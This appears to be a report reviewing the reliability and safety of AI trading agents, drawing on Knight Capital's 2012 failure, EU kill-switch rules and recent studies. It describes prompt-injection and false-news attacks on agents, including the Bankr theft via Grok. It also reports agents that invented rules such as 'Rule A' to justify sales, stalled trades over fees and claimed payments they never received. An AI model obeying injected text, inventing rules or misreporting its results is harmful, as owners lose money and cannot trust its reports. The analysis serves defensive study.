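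Power Peg originally counted how many shares had traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. During the 2012 installation, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly on August 1. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted how much had been filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second.

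Knight had a chance to prevent this, because from about 8:01 that morning an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts. Staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and the fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

Senior staff noticed at the open that positions were growing in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control connected that limit to the router. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions but not their limits, produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

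Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Stopping the router did not remove those positions, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them, up from its first public estimate of $440 million. The firm paid $12 million to settle what SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

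### What carries over to language-model agents

An agent that repeats an order because it hasn't registered that the first one filled has the same basic problem as Power Peg. It needs the same protection, which is code that compares outgoing orders with the original instruction and stops when the totals don't match. Knight's other failures are just as relevant to agents. A position limit that is only displayed on a screen doesn't stop an order, and a warning is useless if nobody reads it. It is also safer to disconnect a faulty agent before trying to repair it.

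Robinhood's employee test let automated tasks run at most once a minute, so a task could have run about 45 times in the period when Knight made 4 million trades. This slower pace gives a person more time to react, but a retail customer may be asleep and has no trading desk watching her account.

A language-model agent's errors may also be harder to recognise. Knight's router produced a flood of trades that no one would have chosen, and a simple limit on the order rate could have caught it. A language-model agent may place one plausible order an hour based on a false premise. A rate limit would not detect this, although the losses might eventually trigger a drawdown halt.

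The SEC found that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing count, but a single retest is not enough for a language-model agent because its answers vary between runs. Returning to an earlier version of the model may also be impossible if the company that hosts it has withdrawn that version.

### Kill functions and testing under EU rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. The requirement does not apply to their retail customers.

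A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the exchanges and other venues it uses. It also has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could stop one faulty agent only by stopping everything. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which oversees EU securities markets, clarified in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

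*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a kill function too. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if a technical fault prevents the member from cancelling them, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. This gives a firm a second way to stop its agent if its own switch fails.

The kill function in RTS 6 covers only unexecuted orders, so it would not have removed Knight's unwanted positions. Other parts of the standard require firms to have plans for managing open positions after a shutdown, to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to test these arrangements every year.

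RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This rule is well suited to the kind of failure Knight had. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Alerts that fast would be enough for an agent that trades once a minute, provided someone is there to respond.

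Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test, away from its live systems, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments and venues, the size and number of orders, and the positions. Each year it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

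These tests are not required for software that only suggests trades for people to carry out by hand. But adding an approval step does not necessarily exempt an agent from the rules. On February 26, ESMA (2026) published non-binding guidance for national regulators on supervising algorithmic trading. Under the guidance, trading is algorithmic if software chooses an order's price, timing or quantity, even when a trader has to authorise the order.

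It also recommends that firms consider retesting after changes to decision rules, kill-switch logic, alert triggers, outside suppliers or machine-learning components. It warns that many small changes can add up to a material change. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but the law firm Macfarlanes reports in *algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence esma supervisory briefing* that regulators expect firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments.

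For a language-model agent, rewording a prompt seems to count as a change to the decision rules. DX Research Group revised its template 24 times, and a firm following this guidance would have had to consider a retest after each revision. An update to a hosted model raises the same issue, even if the firm has not changed its own code.

The guidance also says a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A firm that rents its model from an AI company can meet this by putting the kill switch in its own order gate. It can then block the agent's orders even if the model is still proposing trades.

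## False or hostile information in what the agent reads

An order gate or a kill switch can block an agent's orders, but neither can verify the information behind them. An agent may read data that is wrong by accident, content that someone invented to mislead it, or text that it wrongly treats as an instruction.

An agent can receive wrong data even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a company splits its stock, so that each $10 share becomes ten shares worth $1 each. If the agent's software receives the new price but keeps the old number of shares, the holding appears to have lost 90% of its value, and the agent may sell it.

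False content can mislead an agent only if the agent treats it as true. For example, an invented report that regulators are investigating XYZ contains no instruction, but an agent that accepts the report might sell, as might a person who believed it.

A news article or forum post can contain a sentence that the agent treats as a command from its owner. This is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require the agent to believe a false claim. It works because the model receives its instructions and everything it has looked up as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

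### Selling on a single headline

An agent with order authority can read a false headline and sell in the same decision cycle, whereas a person who gets the headline from a signal system can look for a second report before trading. The agent's sale is still binding if a correction appears a minute later. Someone who plants a false story can profit by selling the stock short beforehand.

People fall for hoaxes too. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. But investors who stopped to check the news, or who weren't watching the market, kept their shares. An agent as fast as TradingAgents, which takes just over four minutes per decision, could have made three decisions in those 16 minutes.

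In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a separate study from their options survey, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how three language models respond to such stories. They gave each model a stock's recent prices, a position of 300 shares and, in half of the cases, an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company, then had it buy, sell or hold. They also replayed four real hoaxes. The table shows how often each model sold.

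| False report | OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna | DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash | Google's gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

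Models that sold after the SEC report sold all or nearly all of their shares. The OpenAI model never traded when there was no headline. It was also the most cautious about the hoaxes and usually replied that the Associated Press and Pentagon items needed confirmation, but it sold every time it read the Emulex release.

A model may also seem sceptical because it remembers a particular hoax, which won't help it with a new one. The Associated Press tweet in the table says "the President" where the original named Barack Obama. When the researchers restored the name, the Google model's selling rate fell from 96% to 28%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax.

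The models in the test could not look for confirmation, as a real agent with a search tool could. Some selling would also be reasonable if the SEC really were investigating. The results are still worrying because the models so often sold a whole position on one unsourced report. A prompt modelled on multi-agent designs, with analysts' summaries and a risk manager urging caution, made little difference. The DeepSeek model still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each headline, and the OpenAI model in at least 20.

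### The TradeTrap experiments

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) falsified an agent's inputs one at a time and measured how its trading changed. It replayed prices from October 1 to 31 for about 100 large US stocks and gave each agent $5,000. It tested an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and next steps, and a procedural one, which follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

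Each cell in the table gives the result with honest inputs, then with falsified ones. Capital in use is the average size of the agent's positions as a share of its money.

| Falsified input | Agent | Return | Capital in use | Largest single holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and social media posts | Adaptive | 11.59% → 5.26% | 84% → 69% | 80% → 77% |
| The agent's own instructions | Adaptive | 7.81% → 0.89% | 75% → 43% | 39% → 100% |
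| The agent's own instructions | Procedural | 0.91% → 0.57% | 21% → 21% | 19% → 16% |
| Stored records of past trades | Adaptive | 7.81% → 1.88% | 75% → 59% | 39% → 43% |
| Stored records of past trades | Procedural | 0.99% → −0.17% | 24% → 31% | 16% → 15% |
| Readings of current holdings | Adaptive | 7.81% → 9.83% | 75% → 88% | 39% → 63% |
| Readings of current holdings | Procedural | 0.91% → −61.02% | 21% → 647% | 19% → 100% |

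The largest loss came from false readings of the account. The procedural agent's software always reported that the agent held a certain stock, so the agent kept selling shares it did not have. The test allowed short selling, and the short position grew until the agent's positions averaged more than six times its capital. The simulated exchange's record of the trades stayed correct. An order gate that checked this record and enforced a leverage limit would have stopped the selling early.

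The adaptive agent received the opposite error. Its software always reported that it held none of a stock, so it kept buying more. Because the market was rising, it earned a higher return than it did with accurate data. Anyone who looked only at returns would have mistaken the fault for an improvement.

In another experiment, a compromised MCP server gave the adaptive agent false prices that showed Microsoft and Apple down about 60%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The false prices recovered the next day, and the agent sold everything. A day later, it wrongly treated the Apple shares as still in its portfolio.

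Yan and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the procedural agent withstands false news better. The agent returned 5.83% with fake news, which they describe as close to its normal result, but its returns with genuine inputs elsewhere in the paper are below 1%. The paper gives no matching run with genuine news.

The tables also give a single return for each condition, so small differences such as 0.91% and 0.57% may be due to chance. The 61% loss is more convincing because it has a clear mechanical cause. The backtest charged no fees, so it understates the harm from overtrading, such as when changing the adaptive agent's instructions raised its number of trades from 47 to 391.

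The researchers changed those instructions directly, so the experiment shows how much damage a successful injection could do, but not how often one would succeed. Wang and Saxena cite tests of general-purpose agents in which injected text succeeded in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. None of these agents traded, and developers have since released newer models. Even a low success rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. With a 10.7% chance each time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 68% of the time (1 − 0.893¹⁰).

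### The FARSIGHT review of 15 academic designs

Wang and Saxena developed FARSIGHT, a method for rating trading agents on how they handle market shocks and attacks. They applied it to 15 designs from research papers, most of which trade stocks. For full credit on source checks, a design had to record where each item came from and require a second source before acting on it. None of the designs did both; eight received partial credit, and seven had no source checks.

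Six of those eight earned it by combining opinions through voting, ranking, debate or a learned policy. This can filter out random errors, but not a false report that all the agents have read. The other two used curated or simulated inputs.

The designs also did poorly on market shocks. Twelve received no credit on at least one of the four measures, and no paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to respond.

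Seven of the designs have published code, and some of it has further problems. Four of the releases save the agent's memories and reuse them without checking them, so one false item could affect many later decisions. Two run model-written code on the owner's computer without isolating it, so hostile text that reached the model could harm more than the trading account.

FARSIGHT counts a safeguard as missing when the paper doesn't describe one, so a running system might still have it. The ratings also involve judgement. A language model applying the same criteria disagreed with the researchers on 53% of the ratings. None of the seven code releases can place an order, so nobody could lose money with one until they connected it to a broker. The missing safeguards still matter because people build on these designs. TradingAgents alone has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

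### Input checks in options agents

Wang and Saxena's options survey found the same gap in software that people can already connect to their accounts. None of the 26 systems authenticates its text sources or checks market data against an independent feed. Eight rely on an instruction to the model to guard against hostile text, which is weak protection because that text reaches the model through the same prompt as the instruction.

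Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 20 enforce no input check outside the model. The survey looked for seven kinds of check, including checks on stored memories and on messages from other agents. One of the two exceptions is tastytrade's interface, which checks the tools and software the agent uses but not whether what it reads is true.

The count is a little unfair to brokers, because a customer's AI application may fetch a news article that the broker never sees and so cannot authenticate. But if the application doesn't check the article either, only the model's judgement can stop a false report from leading to an order.

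### Manipulated orders that stay within the limits

Suppose an invented takeover report lifts XYZ from $10 to $12. The investor's agent acts on the report and buys 125 shares for $1,500. XYZ is on her list of permitted stocks, the order is below her $2,000 limit, and the price matches the latest quote, so the gate accepts the order. When the company denies the report and the stock returns to $10, she has lost $250. The size limit kept the loss from being larger but didn't prevent it, and the price check didn't help because the hoax had moved the quote it relied on.

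An attacker can make an agent lose money on options without changing its view of the stock. A false date for a company's results might lead the agent to buy a call that expires the day before the results come out. The investor may then lose the whole $220 premium, even if the stock later rises as she expected. A maximum-loss limit, like a size limit, would cap the loss but would not detect the false date.

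A text filter can look for hidden commands, invented figures or fake sources, but an article can mislead an agent without any of these. For example, the true statement that protective puts usually expire worthless could mislead a person reviewing an order, and it may also persuade an agent to drop its protection. Wang and Saxena also cite Lee and Park's *Market Signal Injection* (2026), which found that 12 models made different pricing decisions when the number formats, the order of competitors or the commentary changed, even though the data stayed the same. Those agents set prices in simulated markets and did not trade, so the size of the effect may differ for trading agents.

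### What each defence leaves open

A signed feed attaches a code to each item that only the publisher can produce. The agent's software can then confirm who sent the item and that nobody has changed it since. This would help against impostors, because a fake Eli Lilly account could not produce the company's signature. But a signature does not show that the content is true. The fake Emulex release went out through a wire service, which would presumably have signed it. Checking only the name of the source is weaker still, and Wang and Saxena think all four hoaxes would probably have passed that check.

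Requiring a second source protects against a report that only one outlet carries. In a simulated market where agents acted on the fake SEC headline, this requirement removed the headline's effect completely, because no second source in the simulation confirmed the story. In practice, one outlet may copy another, so a false report can pass the check. When the researchers made the check fail for half of 400 agents, the price still fell at least 5% below the stock's true value in 88% of runs. Waiting for confirmation also delays trades on news that turns out to be true.

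The second source has to reach the agent by a separate route. The compromised server in TradeTrap could falsify prices and news together, so they appeared to confirm each other. A second price feed would not catch the stock-split error described earlier, because only the share count was wrong. To catch that, the software would have to compare its holdings with the broker's record.

*TrustTrade* (2026) proposes a softer version, in which an agent gives more weight to reports that are credible and agree with one another. In tests on early 2024 data, this made the agents' decisions more consistent. However, the reports came from language models and could still omit things or frame them misleadingly.

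Software can recompute some figures instead of trusting the text. If a post describes an option as cheap because its implied volatility is 30%, the agent's code can calculate the volatility from the quoted bid and ask prices and discard the claim if the result is 80%. Only three of the 26 options systems derive such figures from a pricing model or a reliable options feed, with checks on the results. The calculation still depends on genuine quotes, and some statistics, such as how today's volatility compares with the past year's, also require reliable historical data.

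Separating instructions from data is the most direct defence against prompt injection. In a system called CaMeL, text the agent retrieves cannot change the sequence of actions it carries out. A trading agent built this way might have a fixed plan to read the news about XYZ and sell 25 shares if the news is bad. A hostile article could not make the agent buy a different stock or send money elsewhere. It could still trigger the sale by falsely reporting bad news, because a news-trading agent has to let the news affect its trades. None of the 26 systems enforces this separation outside the model, and five rely on instructions in the prompt.

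### Confirmed losses

The clearest real loss from prompt injection came from a transfer of tokens, not a market trade. Bankr, a crypto trading bot, accepts commands on X and creates a wallet for each account that interacts with it. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had one of these wallets. In May 2026, an attacker got Grok to post text that Bankr treated as a command, and Bankr sent the attacker about $200,000 in tokens from Grok's wallet. The attacker then sold them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*.

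Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers had not carried the rule over to the new version. Least privilege of the kind DX Terminal Pro used would also have prevented the loss.

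On May 20, Bankr confirmed a second theft, of at least $170,000 from 14 wallets, and promised to repay it in full, according to The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach*. The cause is less certain, because the security researcher who blamed the same trust between Grok and Bankr was quoting Bankr's own bot, and the article's description of the attack closely resembles the earlier case.

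Stolen credentials have caused much larger losses. Breaches at 3Commas, a crypto trading-bot service, exposed about 100,000 of its users' access keys in 2022 and 2023 and contributed to losses of more than $20 million, according to *AI Trading Agents*, a blog post by the crypto exchange Bitfinex. A thief with a key can place orders directly, without misleading a model. Limiting a key to trading prevents withdrawals, but Bitfinex points out that an attacker who controls what an agent reads can still make money from the trades it places. The Lobstar Wilde loss was different, since the agent's developer found no sign of manipulation.

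Confirmed cases of manipulated text causing a losing market trade are much harder to find. They may be rare, but they would also be easy to miss, because the account's records would show a permitted stock, a normal order and a loss, the same as after an ordinary bad trade. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need a copy of what the agent read before placing the order.

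## Whether agents carry out their instructions

An agent that reads only accurate information may still do something its owner didn't ask for. Fidelity is how closely an agent's actions match its instructions, and it is separate from profit. Suppose an investor tells her agent to keep half of a $10,000 account in cash, and it puts $9,000 into stocks. If stocks rise 10%, she gains $900 instead of $500 and may never notice that the agent ignored her, though she would have lost $900 instead of $500 if they had fallen 10%. An agent can also faithfully follow a bad instruction, such as to buy whichever memecoin rose most in the past hour, and lose nearly all the money in the account.

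In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) measured rule-following and profitability separately for four crypto agents run by their own company, Hygentra. Each position had a declared stop price. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, 18% with real orders and the rest in simulation. About 97.5% of the total losses fell within the declared stops. One agent lost an average of 0.043% per trade even though it kept to its rules about as well as the others.

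These figures are weak evidence of whether the models followed instructions, because the model only chose the stop and separate software closed the position. From August 13 to 25, a configuration flag switched off the software's stops during a system migration. The agents also opened 165 positions, about 6% of the total, in two cryptocurrencies outside their declared list of 12 instruments. An order gate that checked against that list would have rejected those orders.

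### Small error rates over thousands of decisions

The longest-running agents in DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin trial with real money, each made more than 6,000 decisions in 21 days. An agent that departed from its instructions in 0.1% of its decisions would average six errors over 6,000 decisions. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 99.8% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰). At the same rate, the system's 7.5 million calls to the model would produce an average of 7,500 errors.

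Errors tend to cluster, because a badly worded instruction can mislead the same agent repeatedly. If one agent in 1,000 got every decision wrong and the others made no mistakes, the average error rate would be only 0.1%, but one owner would have an agent that never followed her instructions. An operator therefore needs to know how many agents are affected as well as the overall rate. Errors also vary in severity, since wrongly waiting five minutes usually matters much less than wrongly selling everything.

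### Failures found before launch

Barton and colleagues spent about three weeks testing DX Terminal Pro's prompt before launch. They ran groups of about 2,000 test agents and replayed 3,000 recorded situations with different versions of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning by what appeared to drive each decision. The table shows the main failures.

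| Failure | What the agents did | Change to the software or prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | Justified sales with rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A" | Removed law-like wording, banned invented rules and told the model that past decisions were not precedents | Fell from 57% of sell decisions to 3% |
| Fixation on fees | Read about the 2.3% fee first and declined to trade | Put the fee beside typical daily price moves of 10% to 50% | Fell from 32.5% of decisions to wait to under 10% |
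| Misread payout | Sold a token whose holders were due compensation | Explained the payout before the price crash | Share of money invested later rose from 42.9% to 78.0% |
| Soft numbers treated as targets | Traded less at the highest activity setting than at the middle one | Replaced percentages with comparisons | Higher settings again produced more trading |
| Trading by the clock | Treated the time since the last trade as a reason to act | Banned fixed schedules and filtered repetitive entries from memory | Fell in the samples, with no figure given |

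An invented rule is especially harmful in an agent that reads its own past decisions. If the agent sells a token because of "Rule A" and the software saves that explanation, the next prompt contains apparent evidence that the rule exists. The agent may then apply the rule again, paying another fee each time. The fall from 57% to 3% is large, but it measures only what the agents wrote, and a model can stop citing a false rule yet still make the same sale for no better reason.

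The payout failure came from an unusual tournament rule under which the operator periodically eliminated the token with the lowest total market value and gave its holders a share of the leading token. When a token called DOGPANTS crashed during an elimination, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding it could have been worth more. The prompt had mentioned the crash before the payout, and the agents treated the crash as proof that the investment had failed. The developers changed the prompt to explain the payout first and let the model decide what to do. The later rise in money invested is weaker evidence that agents followed their instructions, since some owners may have wanted their agents to hold cash.

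The activity setting did not work as intended when the developers used numbers to control how often agents traded. They gave each level a minimum share of decisions in which the agent should wait, and the model treated the minimum as a target. Agents at level 5 traded in 8.3% of decisions, compared with 12.9% at level 4 and 10.7% at level 3. Similarly, some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold a third of the account in each token. They then tried to restore those proportions at every decision, even though each swap cost 2.3%.

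Where information appeared in the prompt also mattered. The developers told the model in one sentence that every trade cost 2.3% in fees. When that sentence was in the eighth paragraph, agents cited fees in 3% of the reasoning samples. When the developers moved it to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74% with the same model. That version of the prompt also introduced the minimum waiting rates, so the move may not explain the whole rise, but those rates give an agent no obvious reason to mention fees.

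The increase in mentions of fees was part of the fixation the developers then had to correct, not an improvement in itself. A related problem affected owners' most urgent instructions, which the prompt allowed to override the general guidance on pacing. The prompt stated this exception after the guidance, and until the developers put it first, the guidance still accounted for 68.6% of decisions to wait. An owner who adds an important rule at the end of a long strategy therefore can't assume that the model will give it the weight she intended.

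### Settings and text in live use

In DX Terminal Pro, where agents traded real money, all five settings changed the agents' behaviour in the intended direction. Agents traded in 2.8% of decisions at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest. The trade-size setting raised the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ETH to about 95%. The settings for holding style and diversification had smaller effects, partly because the system's safety rules also influenced those decisions.

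These are averages, so they don't show how many agents departed from their settings. Owners' written strategies may also account for part of the difference.

Invented reasoning was still common after launch. In their later paper, Barton and colleagues report it in 13.3% of live trades at first and 6.1% by the end of the three weeks. A change to the prompt template cannot explain the decline, because the developers had already frozen it. Among decisions to wait, the rate stayed between 41% and 54%. The pre-launch figure of 3% covered only sales, so it is not directly comparable with the live rates.

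An owner's settings can also conflict with her written strategy, and the group's two systems handled this differently. In DX Terminal Pro, agents at the lowest activity setting traded in 1.51% of decisions, or 3.95% if their owners' written strategies required trading. In DXAP, the later system for trading perpetuals, agents often traded far more than the frequency setting allowed when the written strategy required it.

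In DX Terminal Pro, the settings limited the effect of the text without cancelling it. Insistent text more than doubled the trading rate, although the rate stayed far below the 16.8% at the highest setting. The prompt also told the model to put high-priority strategies above the sliders. Barton and colleagues describe settings as overriding text in this system and text as overriding settings in the second system, but the first claim is too strong.

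An owner who chooses the lowest activity setting and writes "never miss a move" has given her agent two instructions it cannot fully obey together. Either could reasonably take priority, but she needs to know which one does. The group's first paper suggests that the interface should point out such conflicts before trading starts, for example when an owner asks for a permanent holding but selects a short holding period.

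Written rules may also affect some parts of a decision more than others. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that rules in the prompt changed how much its agents invested but not what they bought. An owner who checked only the cash balance could conclude that her agent was following its instructions, even though they had no influence on which stocks it chose.

### How a short list steered the agents' choices

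DXAP's software showed each agent a list of nine contracts out of about 100: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in contracts on the list, compared with the 8.9% expected if they picked at random. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because an owner who wants to follow price trends will often want the biggest gainers anyway.

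Comparing contracts on either side of the list's cut-off gives better evidence that the list itself influenced agents' choices. The third-biggest gainer appeared on the list and the fourth did not, though the two were usually in similar market conditions. Agents opened 290 positions in the third and 160 in the fourth. Barton and colleagues estimate that being just inside the cut-off made a contract 1.75 times as likely to be chosen, with an interval of 1.49 to 2.06. They consider this the only clear causal result in their record.

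An owner might tell her agent to search the whole market and be unable to tell from her instructions that its choice depended largely on how many contracts the developer had listed for the model. The developer could test lists of different lengths, or select contracts to suit each owner's strategy. A longer list would not necessarily be better, because the model would also have to read more text before it reached her rules.

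### Memory errors and reminders

Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after losing track of what it owned. An agent can also fail by following an instruction that its owner has withdrawn. The DXAP agent, for example, held 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy. Loading the owner's latest settings does not solve this if the old strategy is still in the agent's notes, so the software also has to delete those notes or mark them as withdrawn.

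Some DXAP agents claimed to have earned funding payments, although the simulator never paid any. About two-thirds of the software's 77,269 memory operations were meant to condense an agent's notes, but 40% of those made the notes longer.

DX Terminal Pro relied mainly on recent records with labelled sources, such as current holdings and past transactions. Its developers found that retrieving older text that resembled the current situation often increased the risk of invented claims, because the market and the owner's instructions had since changed. They did not test this as carefully as they tested the prompt changes.

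Another possible remedy is to remind the agent of its mandate at every decision. *FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models over 200 simulated trading days. It gave cautious agents a target of 100% cash, balanced agents 50% and aggressive agents 20%. It then measured fidelity by comparing the cash each agent held with its target, regardless of profit.

In a flat market, agents without the reminder missed their target by an average of 39 percentage points, and those with it missed by 34. The reminder brought cautious agents closer to their target in 17 of the 18 models, and in five models they met it exactly. But it made the results of aggressive agents worse in 16 models. Telling an agent to trade decisively when the market offers no reason to trade may produce unnecessary trades.

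Safder and colleagues argue that a mandate loses influence as market information accumulates. Their experiment is poor evidence for this, because the agents without reminders received the mandate and current market data afresh at each decision, not in a growing conversation. Their results may have drifted because each trade changed the portfolio they carried into the next day. The experiment does show that repeating an instruction can change behaviour, and that an owner should test whether it helps before assuming it will.

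### Incomplete and ambiguous orders

The instruction "Buy some XYZ while it's cheap" leaves out the quantity, the highest acceptable price and how long the order should stay open. An agent can ask for these details, guess them or decline to trade.

*Can Large Language Models Effectively Process and Execute Financial Trading Instructions?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 118 incomplete trading instructions. The models always asked for more information, but they failed to ask for needed information in 15% to 43% of cases and asked for unnecessary information in 76% to 92%. For example, a model told to sell 200 Tencent shares at $500 each might ask whether the customer wanted a market or a limit order, although a stated price normally implies a limit order.

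The models date from 2024, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The paper also shows that such orders are hard to score. One instruction was to buy 100 shares of the drinks company Kweichow Moutai while the price was "reasonable". The paper treats this as a complete market order in one example and as an order with a missing price in another. If both readings are defensible, a model that picks either one has not clearly made a mistake.

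More recent studies outside trading find that models still have trouble deciding when to ask for clarification. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models often settled on one reading of an unclear question and gave a confident wrong answer. When prompted to ask for clarification, they either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers had to train a model to do better.

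In five cases with ambiguous commands in *AgentAbstain* (2026), no model pointed out the ambiguity. Some happened to choose the less risky meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake when it held up a harmless action to ask for unnecessary clarification. A trading agent told to "close XYZ" could take this to mean either cancelling an open order or selling the whole holding. If it only cancelled the order, the owner would not know that it had guessed.

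The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of its quality. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method that led a model to ask about 85.6% of unclear instructions and to judge correctly whether a question was needed in about 84% of all cases, clear or unclear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how accurately their models judged when to ask. Needless questions can delay a trading agent and make its user less attentive, just as needless approval requests can.

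*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that agents with an unclear goal would succeed about 15 percentage points more often if they received the information they asked for, but it found only limited improvement in how often they broke constraints. An owner's reply can clarify which stock she meant, but the agent still needs a limit on the size of the order.

The surrounding software also determines whether an agent can ask its owner questions. DX Terminal Pro's agents couldn't, because they could only buy, sell or observe. It is better to catch missing details when the owner writes the strategy. The interface could prompt the owner for permitted assets, a loss limit and an exit rule, and the agent could decline to trade in situations those answers don't cover.

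DX Research Group found that owners who gave specific exit conditions or changes to settings ended in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agents to outperform or pick winners. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents followed concrete instructions more reliably. That is plausible, but the result doesn't establish it, because profit doesn't show whether an agent followed its instructions, and owners who write precise instructions may also be better traders. The group's later paper describes the same figure as a comparison with the median owner, which leaves some doubt about what was measured.

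### The operating layer or the model

DX Research Group's central claim is that an agent's reliability depends more on the operating layer than on the model. The prompt changes before launch and the display list are good evidence that the layer matters.

But evidence that one factor matters does not show that it matters more than another. The live fleets used too few different models to compare the two factors. DX Terminal Pro used a single model, and on July 22, 86 of DXAP's 91 active agents used another from the same Qwen family. A later replay found no measurable difference in decision quality among three models, but it compared the results of their trades, not how well they obeyed their owners.

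The group's work also suggests that models differ. Before launch, it compared several models on 250 trading situations and speculated that Qwen did well partly because it followed instructions literally. In the group's test of building Ethereum swaps, described earlier, using the newer Claude model prevented nine failures in every 100 attempts, and adding the operating layer prevented about four more, nearly all of those that remained.

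Barton and colleagues build operating layers, so they would benefit if customers thought these layers mattered more than the choice of model. Most of their evidence on fidelity also comes from internal prompts and logs that outsiders can't check.

Independent evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. In *AM-Bench*, which does not involve trading, the software around the model had a large effect. An agent framework called NullClaw trailed another, Codex, by 2.3 percentage points without clarification, but led by an estimated 6.4 points once agents received answers to their questions. The models' average ranking did not change. Hua and colleagues cite a live trading benchmark in which agent design explained more of the variation in performance than the model did, but that too concerns results, not how faithfully agents carried out their instructions.

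*FinPersona-Bench* provides contrary evidence, because its models behaved differently under the same instructions. With reminders, five models kept a cautious agent entirely in cash, but one small model, Gemma-3-4B, moved slightly further from the target than it had without reminders.

How much the model matters also depends on the instruction. A well-built operating layer can enforce a rule such as "never spend more than $500" with almost any model, because code can reject every larger order. For "buy companies with sound finances", code can check a few ratios, but the model has to judge the rest. To compare the effects of the model and the operating layer properly, researchers would have to give the same mandates to several models in several layers and count how often the agents depart from each mandate.

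## Why profit is a poor measure of reliability

Most public comparisons of trading agents rank them by profit, not by how often they deviate from their instructions. Profit is easy to measure, and owners care about it. But over a few weeks it depends much more on luck than on skill, and an agent that ignored its instructions may earn more than one that followed them.

### How long a record needs to be

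Suppose an agent beats an index fund by an average of 10% a year, and this margin has a volatility of 10% a year. The annual ratio of excess return to volatility, S, is then 1, which would be excellent for a professional fund. Over T years, the agent's expected lead grows in proportion to T. The typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of T, because good and bad days partly cancel out. Dividing the expected lead by the typical effect of luck gives an approximate formula:

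t = S × √T

Researchers usually look for a t of at least 2, which an agent with no skill would reach about 2% of the time. The table applies the formula to an agent with S = 1. The last column assumes that returns follow a bell curve.

| Length of record | Expected t | Chance that the agent is ahead of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 0.2 | 59% |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 year | 1 | 84% |
| 4 years | 2 | 98% |

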